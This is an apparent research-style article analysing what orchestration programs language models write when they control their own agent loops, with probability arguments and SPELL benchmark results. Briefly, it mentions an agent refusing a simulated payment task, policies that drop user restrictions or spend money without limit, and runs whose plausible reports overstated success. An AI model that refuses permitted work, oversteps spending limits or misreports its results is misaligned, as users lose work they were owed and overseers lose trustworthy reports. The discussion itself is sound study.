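| Summarize a one-page README | A program that returns "Done." | A ReAct-style loop | A single request for a summary |
| Summarize a 400-page README | The same program | The same loop | One request per section, then a request to merge the results |
| Fix a failing test | The same program | The same loop | A loop that edits the code and reruns the test |

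The theorem holds equally for all three, even though the halting model never writes anything like the drafter-and-checker program.

The theorem therefore can't help us work out which of the three models we have. If we thought they were equally likely before reading the proof, we should still think so afterwards, because the proof would be valid in all three cases. A single completion is much more informative, since a model that answers the one-page task with a loop must be the looping model. Even a million programs that return "Done." would not be evidence against the theorem.

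### Does sampling give every program a chance?

Most real models sample their completions at random. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Invisible Leash*, the last step of a standard language model gives every token a positive probability, so every finite completion that the generation rules allow has one too and would turn up eventually with unlimited sampling. But they add that many correct completions are so improbable that they are "effectively invisible under finite sampling".

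The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Suppose a program has 400 tokens, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.9 when its turn comes. The probability of the whole program is then

0.9^400 ≈ 5 × 10^-19

At a billion samples a day, the program would appear about once every 5.5 million years, even though the right token is the most likely one at every step. The result is very sensitive to the probability per token. At 0.99, the chance of sampling the whole program would be about 1.8%, and at 0.999 it would be about 67%.

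### One policy, many programs

However, this calculation gives the probability of one exact text, and we want the probability of a policy. The drafter-and-checker program would work just as well with different variable names, extra comments or its functions in another order. If it has eight variable names, and each could be any of 100 words, there are about 100^8 = 10^16 versions. If each version had a probability of 5 × 10^-19, their total probability would be 0.5%, and the policy would turn up about once in 200 runs.

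The relevant quantity for a policy π is therefore

P(π) = Σ M(q)(c)

where the sum now covers every completion that installs π. This sum has more terms than the one for a single state t. In O'Connor's evaluator, a state is the text of a paused program, so two versions with different variable names can be different states. They count as the same policy if the model can't distinguish them.

We can't always calculate this sum exactly, because no procedure can determine for every pair of programs whether they implement the same policy. We can estimate it by sampling completions and checking what they do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, draw the same distinction for harmful answers. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled response shows a given behavior, however the model words it. Computing the probability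 of one fixed sentence takes much less computation, but they warn that it may not reflect how often the model gives a useful answer.

### How truncation can make the probability zero

Software often excludes improbable tokens before it samples. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. As *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) sets out, the probability of a text is then the product of its tokens' probabilities after truncation. An excluded token has probability zero, so any text that contains one also has probability zero.

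Truncation can exclude ordinary tokens. In an example from *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), GPT-2 assigns "is" a probability of 0.96 after the words "My name". With p = 0.95, "is" alone meets the threshold, so the software can never pick "was". In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) used five open models to measure how often truncation would exclude the tokens in human-written novels, Wikipedia articles and news reports. It would have excluded about 18% of them at k = 10, and about 8% at either k = 50 or p = 0.9. These rates are for prose and may differ for programs.

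Excluding one token doesn't necessarily rule out a policy, because another version of the program may avoid that token. The policy's total probability is zero only if every version contains an excluded token. For example, suppose an evaluator has only one instruction that calls the model, and wherever a program could use it, every token that could begin it ranks below 50th. With k = 50, the model will never write a self-call. Every policy that takes a further turn then has zero probability, even though the evaluator would run such a program. Raising k to 100 might make all those policies possible again without changing the model. Garcés Arias and colleagues point out that what is unreachable depends on both the model and the decoding rule.

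Truncation does not contradict the theorem, because O'Connor's assumption that any quoted program is an allowed completion is about what the evaluator would accept. The assumption would often fail if we counted only completions that the sampling software can produce. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, since it leaves one completion for each prompt, and so at most one next state.

### A universal machine with explicit probabilities

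There is a well-known theory that does get predictions out of a universal machine. Ray Solomonoff described it in 1964 as a way to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Imagine feeding a universal Turing machine U with random bits from a fair coin. A particular program of |p| bits comes up with probability 2^-|p|, so the probability that the machine's output begins with the string x is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^-|p|

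where the sum covers the programs p whose output begins with x. To predict the next symbol, we compare the total for x followed by 0 with the total for x followed by 1.

For example, suppose we have seen 20 zeros, and only two programs matter. One has 10 bits and prints zeros forever. The other has 15 bits and prints 20 zeros followed by ones. Their weights are 2^-10 and 2^-15, a ratio of 32 to 1, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 32/33, or about 97%.

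The prediction comes from the weights. Universality only ensures that every computable sequence has some program. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) shows this by changing the machine. There are infinitely many universal machines, and on some, which the paper calls "gruesome", the program that switches to ones is the shorter of the two. If we swap the two lengths in the example, the probability of another zero falls to about 3%. Two machines that can both run every program can therefore make opposite predictions from the same data.

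Defenders of Solomonoff's theory reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a bound for sequences that follow a fixed rule. If the true rule has prior weight w, the probabilities the method assigns to wrong next symbols add up to at most ln(1/w) over the whole infinite sequence. This is about 7 for w = 2^-10 and about 693 for w = 2^-1000. So every universal machine eventually leads to good predictions, but a bad choice can mean hundreds of mistakes first.

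Averaging over machines doesn't remove the need to choose weights either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a second prior over the machines and shows that, if it includes all the universal ones, the class of resulting priors doesn't change.

Even the long-run reassurance disappears when the task is to choose actions. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, weights them by a universal prior and picks the action with the highest expected reward. They proved that for any computable way of acting, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it, as long as the expected reward from doing so stays above a small amount ε.

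The proof gives a large weight to one additional environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever after any deviation. The agent therefore expects a reward of less than ε from deviating, so it never deviates and never learns that deviating would not actually have ended its rewards. AIXI still considers every computable environment, but its behavior depends entirely on the weights.

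A language model also puts weights on programs. At a probability of 0.9 per token, our 400-token program has about the same weight as a 61-bit program in Solomonoff's prior. Unlike Solomonoff's theory, O'Connor's theorem doesn't specify these weights. Solomonoff's convergence result doesn't apply here either, because it requires a predictor that keeps revising its weights as it sees more of one sequence. Nothing comparable makes two language models write the same orchestration programs.

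### Neither hope nor fear follows

Universality alone doesn't justify optimism about the agents a model will write. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, had a model program new agents in code, and noted that because most programming languages are Turing complete, this "theoretically enables the learning of any possible agentic system". But Turing completeness concerns only one part of their framework, the search space, which determines which agents are possible. A search algorithm determines which ones get tried, and an evaluation function determines which ones count as good.

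Knowing that a good program exists is of little use. As Lu points out, even in an undecidable problem, for any single input one of the programs `return "yes"` and `return "no"` is right, and the whole difficulty is choosing between them.

A larger set of programs can also make the choice harder. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that stores its work in a graph of tasks and responses, and proves that the system is Turing complete even though the agent reads only a limited amount at a time. But because the agent can rewrite any earlier response, the system has so many possible states that an effective policy is difficult to learn. The paper therefore then studies a restricted version in which the agent can only move forward and can't rewrite past responses.

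O'Connor's case for optimism is that a model trained to write its own orchestration might find better strategies than people have, since learned methods have overtaken hand-designed ones before. O'Connor leaves the question open, and the theorem doesn't make either answer more likely.

Likewise, the existence of a harmful completion is no reason to expect a model to write it. Some completion installs a policy that leaves the user's restrictions out of every later prompt, and another installs one that starts new model calls until the money runs out. But others install policies that repeat the restrictions in every prompt, or stop to ask the user before each purchase. If the existence of a completion were a reason to expect its policy, we would have to expect all of these at once.

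Small probabilities matter more for harms than for benefits. If a model writes a superior program once in a million runs, users will hardly benefit. If it writes a destructive one that often, there is only about a 0.1% chance of seeing it in 1,000 test runs, but a billion runs would produce it about 1,000 times. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast such rare behavior. They measure how likely each query in a small set is to elicit it, then extrapolate from the highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method starts from measurements of a particular model, which a theorem about an evaluator cannot provide.

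The theorem does refute the argument that a policy can't occur because the evaluator doesn't support it. For example, a developer might say an agent will never run as a team of drafters and checkers because nobody built that feature. If the evaluator is Turing-complete and can call the model, a short program is enough to add it. To rule out a policy, the developer needs another reason, such as a missing tool, a limit on calls or output length, or evidence about what the model writes. Critics make the same mistake when they say self-programmed agents are stuck with simple loops because the system comes with nothing more elaborate.

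### From a possible program to a better result

The drafter-and-checker policy is available to the model. To predict whether the model will produce better README summaries by using it, we still need to know whether the model can write the program, whether it tends to, whether the program runs correctly, and whether it improves the summaries.

In a practical sense, the model can write the program if some reasonable prompt makes P(π) large enough for the program to appear within a modest number of attempts. The prompt might describe the policy and ask for it. The looping model in the earlier example might write the program when asked, but we can't tell from its answers to the three tasks.

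Whether a model tends to write the program depends on P(π) for the prompt the seed actually sends, and that prompt may mention only the README. O'Connor tested whether models could write particular orchestration patterns when asked, and also examined what they wrote on ordinary tasks.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues on reasoning problems shows that what a model can produce may differ greatly from what it tends to produce. They compared a base model with a version trained further with rewards for answers that a program could check. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, the base model solved 12% in a single attempt and the trained model solved 96%. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both solved all of them, so the training had mostly made the model more likely to produce answers it could already produce. A model that succeeds more often on a single attempt can also solve fewer problems when both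 models get many attempts. On a task that involved counting legs, the trained model solved 28% with one attempt and the base model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and the trained model solved 30%.

Even if the model tries to write the drafter and checker, the program may contain a mistake. A missing parenthesis may stop it from running, and a subtler mistake may produce a program that runs but follows a slightly different policy.

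Finally, a correct program may improve the summaries with one model but not with another, because the result also depends on how M responds to the prompts that the program sends. If M tends to approve every draft, the checker adds a call and changes nothing. If M tends to find faults in good drafts, the second draft may be worse than the first.

These factors can combine in unexpected ways. Suppose the model's usual program produces a good summary in 60% of runs, and a correct drafter and checker would raise this to 70%. The model attempts the new policy in 20% of runs, but half of these programs crash and return nothing. The average change is

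0.2 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 60) = −5 percentage points

so the success rate falls to 55%, although the policy is available, the model can write it, and it helps whenever it works. With these numbers, more than six in seven of the programs would have to run correctly before attempting the policy improved the average.

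## What did models write when given full control of orchestration?

O'Connor tested what models write in SPELL, the Lisp dialect for self-programmed agents, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. No model had been trained in SPELL, so each had to learn it from a system prompt of about 3,000 words while solving its task.

### How SPELL turns a program into a prompt

In the earlier examples, a program built the next prompt and passed it to the model. In SPELL, the prompt is the first part of a program, and the model writes the rest. The following program summarizes README.md in two turns. The notes after the semicolons show where each line came from.

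```
(quine completion (eval (do
  (quine prompt "Summarize README.md.")                   ; user
  '(!extend)                                              ; starting program
  '(!call-now text (io/read-file "README.md"))            ; model, turn 1
  (def text "1: Renames photographs by the date taken.")  ; !call-now
  "A tool that renames photographs by date."              ; model, turn 2
)))
```

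The run starts with the first three lines. `!extend` calls the model, which receives those lines without their closing parentheses and adds the fourth line. SPELL closes the parentheses and runs the result. `!call-now` then reads the file, adds a line that defines `text` as the file's contents, and calls the model again with the longer program. This time the model adds only a summary. Since the summary contains no further call, the program returns it and the run ends.

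A program needs access to its own source code to pass on a longer copy of itself, and the `quine` form provides that access. `(quine completion ...)` gives the name `completion` to the whole expression, including the word `quine`, and then evaluates the code inside. `!call-now` takes the code stored under that name and adds the tool's result to it.

The program on the second turn contains the program from the first, so in an ordinary language, running it would read the file and call the model again, endlessly. SPELL avoids this by letting only the last expression act on the outside world. The apostrophe before `(!call-now ...)` marks it as data, as `quote` does. `do` works through the expressions in order and returns the last one, and only the outer `eval` can use tools or call the model. On the first turn, the last expression is the `!call-now` line, so `eval` runs it. On the second turn,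 the summary comes last, so `eval` doesn't run the `!call-now` line again, and the line stays in the program as a record of the earlier call.

Each self-call starts with a fresh set of variables, so the second program can use `text` only because its source code defines it.

Since the program is also the context, a model can shorten its context by deleting code. `!peek` works like `!call-now`, except that the result stays in the program for only one turn. After peeking at a 1,000-line file, the model can use `persist` to keep ten lines, so that the next prompt includes only those ten, whereas a ReAct loop would keep all 1,000.

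### What GPT-5.4 wrote on ordinary coding tasks

O'Connor gave GPT-5.4 two sets of programming tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 real issues from Python projects on GitHub, each of which requires a patch that passes the benchmark's tests. Terminal-Bench 1.1 has 80 command-line tasks with hidden tests. GPT-5.4 attempted every task at low, medium and high reasoning effort, making 900 runs on SWE-bench Lite and 240 on Terminal-Bench. O'Connor counted the functions the model wrote in 898 of the SWE-bench Lite runs and 227 of the Terminal-Bench runs.

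| Function | What it does | SWE-bench Lite runs | Terminal-Bench runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `!call-now` | Uses tools, keeps the results and calls the model again | 872 (97%) | 207 (91%) |
| `!peek` | Does the same, but keeps the results for one turn | 452 (50%) | 89 (39%) |
| `rethink` | Replaces earlier code with a new note | 331 (37%) | 60 (26%) |
| `persist` | Saves part of a result before it disappears | 29 (3%) | 12 (5%) |
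| `if` | Chooses between two branches | 4 (0.4%) | 8 (4%) |
| `leaf-llm` | Sends the model a plain-text question | 0 | 3 (1%) |
| Agent functions | Start or contact another agent | 0 | 1 (0.4%) |
| `!llm-self` | Makes a self-call with any chosen prompt | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.4 mostly wrote an ordinary agent loop, one turn at a time. On each turn it called some tools and passed the results to another turn. Runs lasted about nine turns on average on SWE-bench Lite and between six and eight on Terminal-Bench. The model often combined several tool calls in one program, and over three quarters of its turns on SWE-bench Lite included at least two.

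The zeros for `!llm-self` mean that GPT-5.4 never wrote a self-call directly, for instance to repeat one in a loop or to give part of the task to a fresh copy of itself. O'Connor counted only the functions in the model's own text. Every turn in these runs still came from a self-call, because `!extend`, `!call-now` and `!peek` all use `!llm-self` internally.

The only use of an agent function was a mistake. On a Terminal-Bench task, the model tried to question an agent called `:explore`. No agent with that name was running, so the call failed and the model continued alone. The configuration defined a helper called "explore", but programs have to call it through a different function. O'Connor's main text mentions two attempts at delegation, though the detailed counts record only this one. There were also only nine extra plain-text model calls, six of them from one run on the text adventure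 game Zork, in which GPT-5.4 asked for a walkthrough and tried to follow it but still failed the task.

GPT-5.4 chose the pruning as an orchestration policy. At high effort on SWE-bench Lite, it removed code 17.5% as long as the full program on an average turn, compared with 2.8% at low effort. But the system prompt had told the model that "context tokens are your scarcest resource" and explained when to use `!peek`. The figures show that GPT-5.4 could follow this advice, but not whether it would have pruned without it.

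The same prompt may have encouraged the plain loop. It explained `!llm-self` and the agent functions, but said that a program should usually end with exactly one expression that starts a new turn. The tasks also gave the model little reason to do anything else, since one agent can easily manage a nine-turn repair. These counts don't rule out that GPT-5.4 would delegate more on tasks that take hundreds of turns.

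GPT-5.4's loop did differ from a fixed one in one respect. A model that installs the drafter and checker gives up control of the later turns, but GPT-5.4 kept control by writing each turn separately. As O'Connor notes, turns that extend the program in this way naturally remain SPE states. The model could therefore have switched to another policy at almost any point in these runs, but it hardly ever did.

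### What GPT-5.4 wrote on request

To find out whether GPT-5.4 could write anything more complex, O'Connor asked it to organize three games. Each game stands for a pattern that might be useful in real work:

- In the auction, three separate self-calls each bid for a painting, and the main program picks the highest bid. This resembles asking for several answers and keeping the best one.
- In the telephone game, a sentence passes through eight self-calls, each of which rewords it. This resembles a fixed sequence of processing steps.
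- In twenty questions, which O'Connor shortened to eight turns, the main program chooses a secret animal. A new self-call asks each question after seeing only the public transcript. This resembles a worker and a checker.

A successful telephone program contained a loop that, in simplified form, did the following:

```
message := "The museum closes at five because the winter storm is approaching."
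repeat 8 times:
    message := self_call("Reword this, keeping its meaning: " + message)
```

In these synchronous versions, the main program waits for each self-call to finish. In asynchronous versions, the model had to start agents that ran at the same time and exchanged messages. O'Connor ran each game eight times per model and added GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, to the asynchronous test.

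| Game | Synchronous, GPT-5.4 | Asynchronous, GPT-5.4 | Asynchronous, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 8/8 | 3/8 | 8/8 |
| Telephone | 4/8 | 5/8 | 6/8 |
| Twenty questions | 7/8 | 1/8 | 8/8 |
| Total | 19/24 | 9/24 | 22/24 |

Another model, GPT-5.5, scored the synchronous games by checking whether the programs followed the requested pattern and the players kept to the rules. Seven of the eight telephone runs ended with a plausible report, but only four passed, so judging the runs by their reports alone would have overestimated the model. One of the four that passed made its first self-call outside the loop.

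GPT-5.6 Sol graded the asynchronous games, including its own, which is a reason to be cautious about the comparison. The scores also include partial credit for runs that worked only after the model recovered from an error, or in which a player broke a rule. In one such run, a worker sent its question to `:orchestrator`, got an error because no agent had that name, and then used the correct name, `:main`. Without partial credit, the totals fall to 3 of 24 for GPT-5.4 and 9 of 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

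GPT-5.4 often sent malformed messages or addressed agents that did not exist. In the auction, it sometimes made up the bids with ordinary self-calls instead of collecting them from the bidders it had started. Eight of its runs reached the 15-minute time limit, although one had already completed a valid relay. The limit did not work during the first 12 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the conditions were not quite equal. GPT-5.6 Sol failed twice, both times on the telephone game. In one run it used up its attempts to recover from errors, and in the other, mentioned earlier, the chain of agents kept growing.

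With eight runs per game, the individual scores are imprecise. A score of 4 out of 8 is compatible with a true success rate from about 22% to 78%. The two GPT-5.4 columns are also hard to compare, because the asynchronous games had different instructions and ran on a later version of SPELL.

Even so, GPT-5.4 composed self-calls as instructed in 19 of 24 games but composed none in 1,125 coding runs. Inability therefore can't explain why it never used the synchronous patterns in the coding runs. It may partly explain why the model avoided concurrent agents, since the model mishandled messages in most attempts.

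The games test only whether GPT-5.4 can turn a described design into a working program. The synchronous prompts named `!llm-self`, and the telephone prompt explicitly asked for a loop, so the model did not have to recognize that a task called for such a design or invent one.

### Did self-written orchestration solve more tasks?

O'Connor compared SPELL with two coding agents that have fixed loops, Codex CLI (OpenAI's command-line agent) and mini-swe-agent (a simple academic agent whose only tool is a shell). The comparison also included LongBench v2, which asks multiple-choice questions about long documents, and AppWorld, in which an agent carries out everyday tasks in simulated apps. The table shows results for GPT-5.4 at medium effort and the total cost of the model calls.

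| Benchmark | SPELL | Codex CLI | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 1.1 | 36/80 (45%), $25.72 | 39/80 (49%), $46.96 | 44/80 (55%), $30.71 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 171/300 (57%), $102.12 | 172/300 (57%), $161.82 | 168/300 (56%), $86.57 |
| LongBench v2 | 122/200 (61%), $27.83 | 135/200 (68%), $25.58 | |
| AppWorld | 24/57 (42%), $32.99 | 36/57 (63%), $10.98 | |

On the coding tasks, SPELL solved about as many problems as Codex CLI for 55% to 63% of the cost. It used far fewer tokens, about 7 million on Terminal-Bench compared with 51 million for Codex CLI. At least part of that reduction comes from pruning, which shortens the program that is sent again on every turn. Cost fell less than token use because SPELL's agent wrote about three times as much output per task, and an output token costs 60 times as much as a cached input token. On SWE-bench Lite, high effort helped Codex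 CLI more than SPELL, with Codex CLI solving 185 tasks while SPELL stayed at 171.

The results for mini-swe-agent, which uses a fixed loop, make it hard to credit the savings to self-written orchestration. It matched SPELL on SWE-bench Lite at 15% lower cost. On Terminal-Bench it cost 19% more but was more accurate. It solved nine tasks that SPELL's agent failed, and failed only one that SPELL's agent solved. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

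With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, SPELL solved 42 of 80 Terminal-Bench tasks for about $54, as did Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code.

SPELL did worst on AppWorld, where it cost three times as much as Codex CLI. Codex CLI solved 13 tasks that SPELL's agent failed, while the reverse happened only once. In eight or nine of the 13, SPELL's agent searched for the wrong thing, used the wrong data source, took a wrong action or submitted its answer incorrectly. It refused one task, a simulated payment, and in three others it may have done what the user asked but been marked wrong. O'Connor could not identify a single cause. Possible explanations include a style of pruning that suits code better than apps, the prompt, and habits that GPT-5.4 learned in training and could not easily transfer to a new language.

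Recursive language models (RLMs), which also write code to manage their own work, have shown a similar pattern, with a large loss of accuracy on one task and almost none on another. *DAR* (2026), a study of reasoning about rules, compared direct answers with an RLM that used the same model throughout. On a task called Airline, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 86% with direct answers to 12.5% with the RLM. On a yes-or-no task, it fell only from 70% to 68%.

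None of these comparisons isolates the effect of who controls the loop, because the agents also had different tools and prompts, and OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5.4 to work well with Codex CLI. A better test would change only who writes the loop. The version with a fixed loop could use SPELL's ready-made ReAct loop, which hides the language from the model.

### How often did other models fail?

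O'Connor also tested seven models in SPELL on smaller sets of 32 Terminal-Bench and 31 SWE-bench Lite tasks. Errors here include timeouts.

| Model | Terminal-Bench: solved | Errors | SWE-bench Lite: solved | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 | 5 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13 | 13 | 18 | 8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 7 |
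| Kimi-K2.6 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 13 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

Every model solved some tasks in a language it had never trained on, but errors were common. Some errors broke the rules that make SPELL safe to rerun. Kimi-K2.6 tried to read a file outside the last expression, which is the only place where tools are available. Other errors came from the model's knowledge of other languages. An earlier version of Qwen used `println`, a standard printing command that exists in Clojure, the Lisp dialect SPELL is based on, but not in SPELL.

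Some errors had causes other than programming mistakes. On the full Terminal-Bench set, five tasks timed out during testing for both SPELL and Codex CLI. Fable 5's provider refused its requests on seven tasks. With samples this small, a difference of two or three solved tasks between models means little.

How a model had to submit its code greatly affected its results. In the main tests, each model put its code into a field reserved for SPELL programs. In an earlier setup, O'Connor had three open models continue the program directly, as the design of the language would suggest. GLM-5.1 then solved 1 of 32 Terminal-Bench tasks and Kimi-K2.6 solved none, compared with 12 each in the main setup, though the two sets of tasks were not identical. One clear cause was that the models often inserted into the program the markers that normally surround their private reasoning, and SPELL could not parse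 the result.

O'Connor's detailed feature counts cover only GPT-5.4, and other models may organize their work differently. Claude Opus 4.6 used about twice as many turns per task as GPT-5.4, mainly because it worked much longer on tasks it failed. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of delegated calls in RLMs varied widely between models, and that the ranking changed with the task. Qwen3-Coder made about 500 calls in an average successful run on one benchmark, far more than GPT-5, but GPT-5 made the most on another.

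### Newer models and similar systems

Developers have since released models such as Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3. No one besides O'Connor appears to have published a test of SPELL, but several groups have tested newer models in systems that give them some of the same control.

The closest system is the one Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) built around a context file in *Context Language Models*. The file holds everything the model will see on its next turn. The model can edit it with ordinary shell commands, so it controls its next prompt, as in SPELL. But the harness still runs an outer loop that calls the model on every turn and adds new text to the end of the file unless the model changes it.

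Without special training, models wrote more varied programs in this system than GPT-5.4 did on O'Connor's coding tasks. In one run, a model kept a scoreboard of the agents working for it and updated it 163 times, while its context stayed between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. In another, a model defined a function to shorten old search results and used it 37 times. On a benchmark of difficult web searches, the open model Qwen3.6-27B was 11.4% more accurate with this system than with the best alternative, and used 21.5% less computation.

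Shao and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate what models can do and did not count how often such behavior occurred, so the examples can't be compared directly with O'Connor's counts. Differences in conditions may also matter. Some of Shao and colleagues' tasks took hundreds or thousands of turns, and their main experiments limited the context to about 32,000 tokens. A model that keeps running out of context has much more reason to organize its notes than one that finishes in nine turns.

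*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a system based on RLMs, again with an outer loop. One task was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Kimi K3 wrote a function for running experiments and used it for about 90 trial runs and all 19 of its confirmed records. In its developer's own command-line agent, the same model edited files directly and never wrote such a function. What a model writes therefore depends on the system as well as the model. But the choice of system had little effect on the final records compared with random variation between runs.

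Karten and colleagues also used LongBench v2, one of the benchmarks on which SPELL trailed Codex CLI. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Prime Agent scored 71.4% and Codex 70.4%. The researchers reported no margins of error, so the result is best read as a tie. It suggests that giving a model a programming environment does not necessarily reduce accuracy on long documents, although both the model and the system had changed since O'Connor's test.

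Other evidence suggests that GPT-5.4's habit of writing one turn at a time was sensible. *AgentOrch* (2026) compared programs that set out the whole workflow in advance with agents that chose each step after seeing the last result. Across 650 procedures, the complete programs were 13.8% accurate and the step-by-step agents 46.4%. Errors affected 70.7% of the runs with complete programs and 0.5% of the step-by-step runs. The theorem guarantees that a model can write a complete loop in one completion, but doing so was much less reliable on these tasks. Complete programs can save calls, however. Claude Opus 5 needed about 18 times as many calls when it worked step by step.

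Commercial products now also use model-written orchestration. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) lists Claude Code and Codex among the agents that have adopted code to call tools and other agents. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a feature in which Claude writes a script that runs tens to hundreds of agents in parallel. A separate runtime executes the script in the background while the user's main session continues.

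These workflows are far more elaborate than anything GPT-5.4 wrote on O'Connor's coding tasks, but users often ask for them. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* gives example prompts that tell Claude to "use a workflow" to rename part of a program or run a tournament between possible product names. Like O'Connor's games, such requests show what a model can write when someone tells it which kind of program to use.

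## Do instructions, training or automated search change what gets written?

Rewriting the prompt q or training the model M further can change P(π), the probability that M answers q with a program that installs the policy π. People can also generate many candidate programs, test them and keep the best, so an unlikely program only has to turn up once. None of these methods adds to the policies that a Turing-complete evaluator can run.

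### General advice and specific requests

GPT-5.4 worked alone in its coding runs, and O'Connor tested whether the prompt caused this. SPELL has optional blocks of advice, called reminders, that a program can add to its context. For 32 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, O'Connor replaced the usual starting program with one that showed GPT-5.4 the documentation for its file and shell tools, a reminder about coding and a reminder about orchestration. The agent solved 20 of the tasks, and it never started another agent in the 29 runs with complete records.

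Zero out of 29 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, so the advice may have had a small effect. GPT-5.4 may also have been right not to delegate such short repairs, and the experiment doesn't show whether it overlooked the advice or didn't need it.

A specific request had a much larger effect. In the concurrent version of the telephone game, the prompt asked for a relay through three agents but did not name the functions for creating them. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol still used SPELL's agent functions in every trial, though not always correctly. So GPT-5.4 does start other agents when organizing them is the task. O'Connor also cites earlier work on context management in which prompts that prescribed a behavior worked better than prompts that only described the features.

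In another experiment, O'Connor tested only the coding reminder, which prescribes a cycle of research, planning, implementation and verification. GPT-5.4 attempted all 80 Terminal-Bench tasks with and without the reminder.

| Reasoning effort | Solved without reminder | Solved with reminder | Cost without | Cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | 35 | $12.26 | $19.11 |
| Medium | 36 | 40 | $25.72 | $27.36 |
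| High | 40 | 43 | $40.72 | $37.88 |

At medium effort, the agent with the reminder solved eight tasks that the default agent failed, and failed four that the default agent solved. If the reminder made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 39% of the time. At high effort the split was five to two, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time. The gains may therefore be due to chance. But the reminder did change how the agent worked. At low effort, token use rose from 10.1 million to 22.5 million, but the agent solved no more tasks.

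In the main experiments, GPT-5.4 could have displayed the coding reminder on its own with a single instruction, but it did not do so in any of 1,125 runs. A self-programmed agent can choose what it reads next, but here the model saw the reminder only when a person put it in the starting program.

### The same prompt with different models

The effect of an instruction also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues wrote the system prompt for their recursive language model (RLM) with GPT-5 in mind. It "strongly encouraged" the main model to delegate work to other model calls "as much as possible". With the same prompt, Qwen3-Coder tried to delegate nearly everything and made thousands of calls on basic tasks. The researchers had to add a sentence warning it against too many calls, which GPT-5 had not needed. Since q was the same in both cases, the difference came from M. A developer who switches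 models therefore can't assume that an old prompt will produce the same kind of program.

Worked examples can help too. Zhang and colleagues varied the examples in GPT-5's system prompt on OOLONG, a benchmark where the model must label nearly every entry in a long list and combine the labels. Examples of complete RLM runs improved the model's first attempt at dividing the task and its final score, even when an example came from an unrelated task.

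The largest effects came from hints about how to divide a problem. LongCoT-Mini is a set of long reasoning problems with many interdependent parts. The table shows the percentage that GPT-5.2 solved in each subject.

| Method | Overall | Mathematics | Computer science | Chemistry | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.7 | 26.0 | 40.4 | 37.0 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 50.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
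| RLM with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the RLM did much better than direct answers on logic and chess but much worse on mathematics and computer science. With hints, the model wrote programs that represented each problem as a graph of smaller ones and used model calls to solve them in order. So GPT-5.2 could write a better program for the mathematics problems than it usually did. But the model was not the only author of these programs, because the hints came from people who had worked out how to divide the problems.

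### Rewarding correct answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* applied this method to two open models working as RLMs. The models earned rewards for their results, with no bonus for delegating. They trained on short versions of long-text problems and were then tested on eight harder benchmarks. In a second experiment, they trained on artificial tasks designed to resemble the benchmarks.

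| Model and training | Average score | Runs with a delegated call | Delegated calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no further training | 15.3 | 49.5% | 697 |
| Rewards on short tasks | 22.3 | 35.8% | 417 |
| Rewards on artificial tasks | 25.0 | 55.9% | 1,031 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no further training | 46.1 | 43.2% | 87 |
| Rewards on short tasks | 48.5 | 42.4% | 214 |
| Rewards on artificial tasks | 52.9 | 45.2% | 27 |

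Training on the short tasks made Qwen3-30B-A3B, the weaker model, delegate less often and rely more on ordinary code. After the same training, Qwen3.8-27B delegated in about the same share of runs as before, but its average number of calls more than doubled. Training on the artificial tasks increased the number of calls for Qwen3-30B-A3B and reduced it for Qwen3.8-27B. The average score rose in all four cases, so a higher score doesn't show whether a model has learned to delegate more.

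The result of reinforcement learning depends on the starting model, because training can only reward programs that the model already writes at least occasionally. Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of runs when it uses only ordinary code, and in 30% when it delegates, because it almost always phrases its sub-questions badly. Rewarding correct answers will then make it delegate less, even if delegating with well-phrased sub-questions would succeed in 60% of runs.

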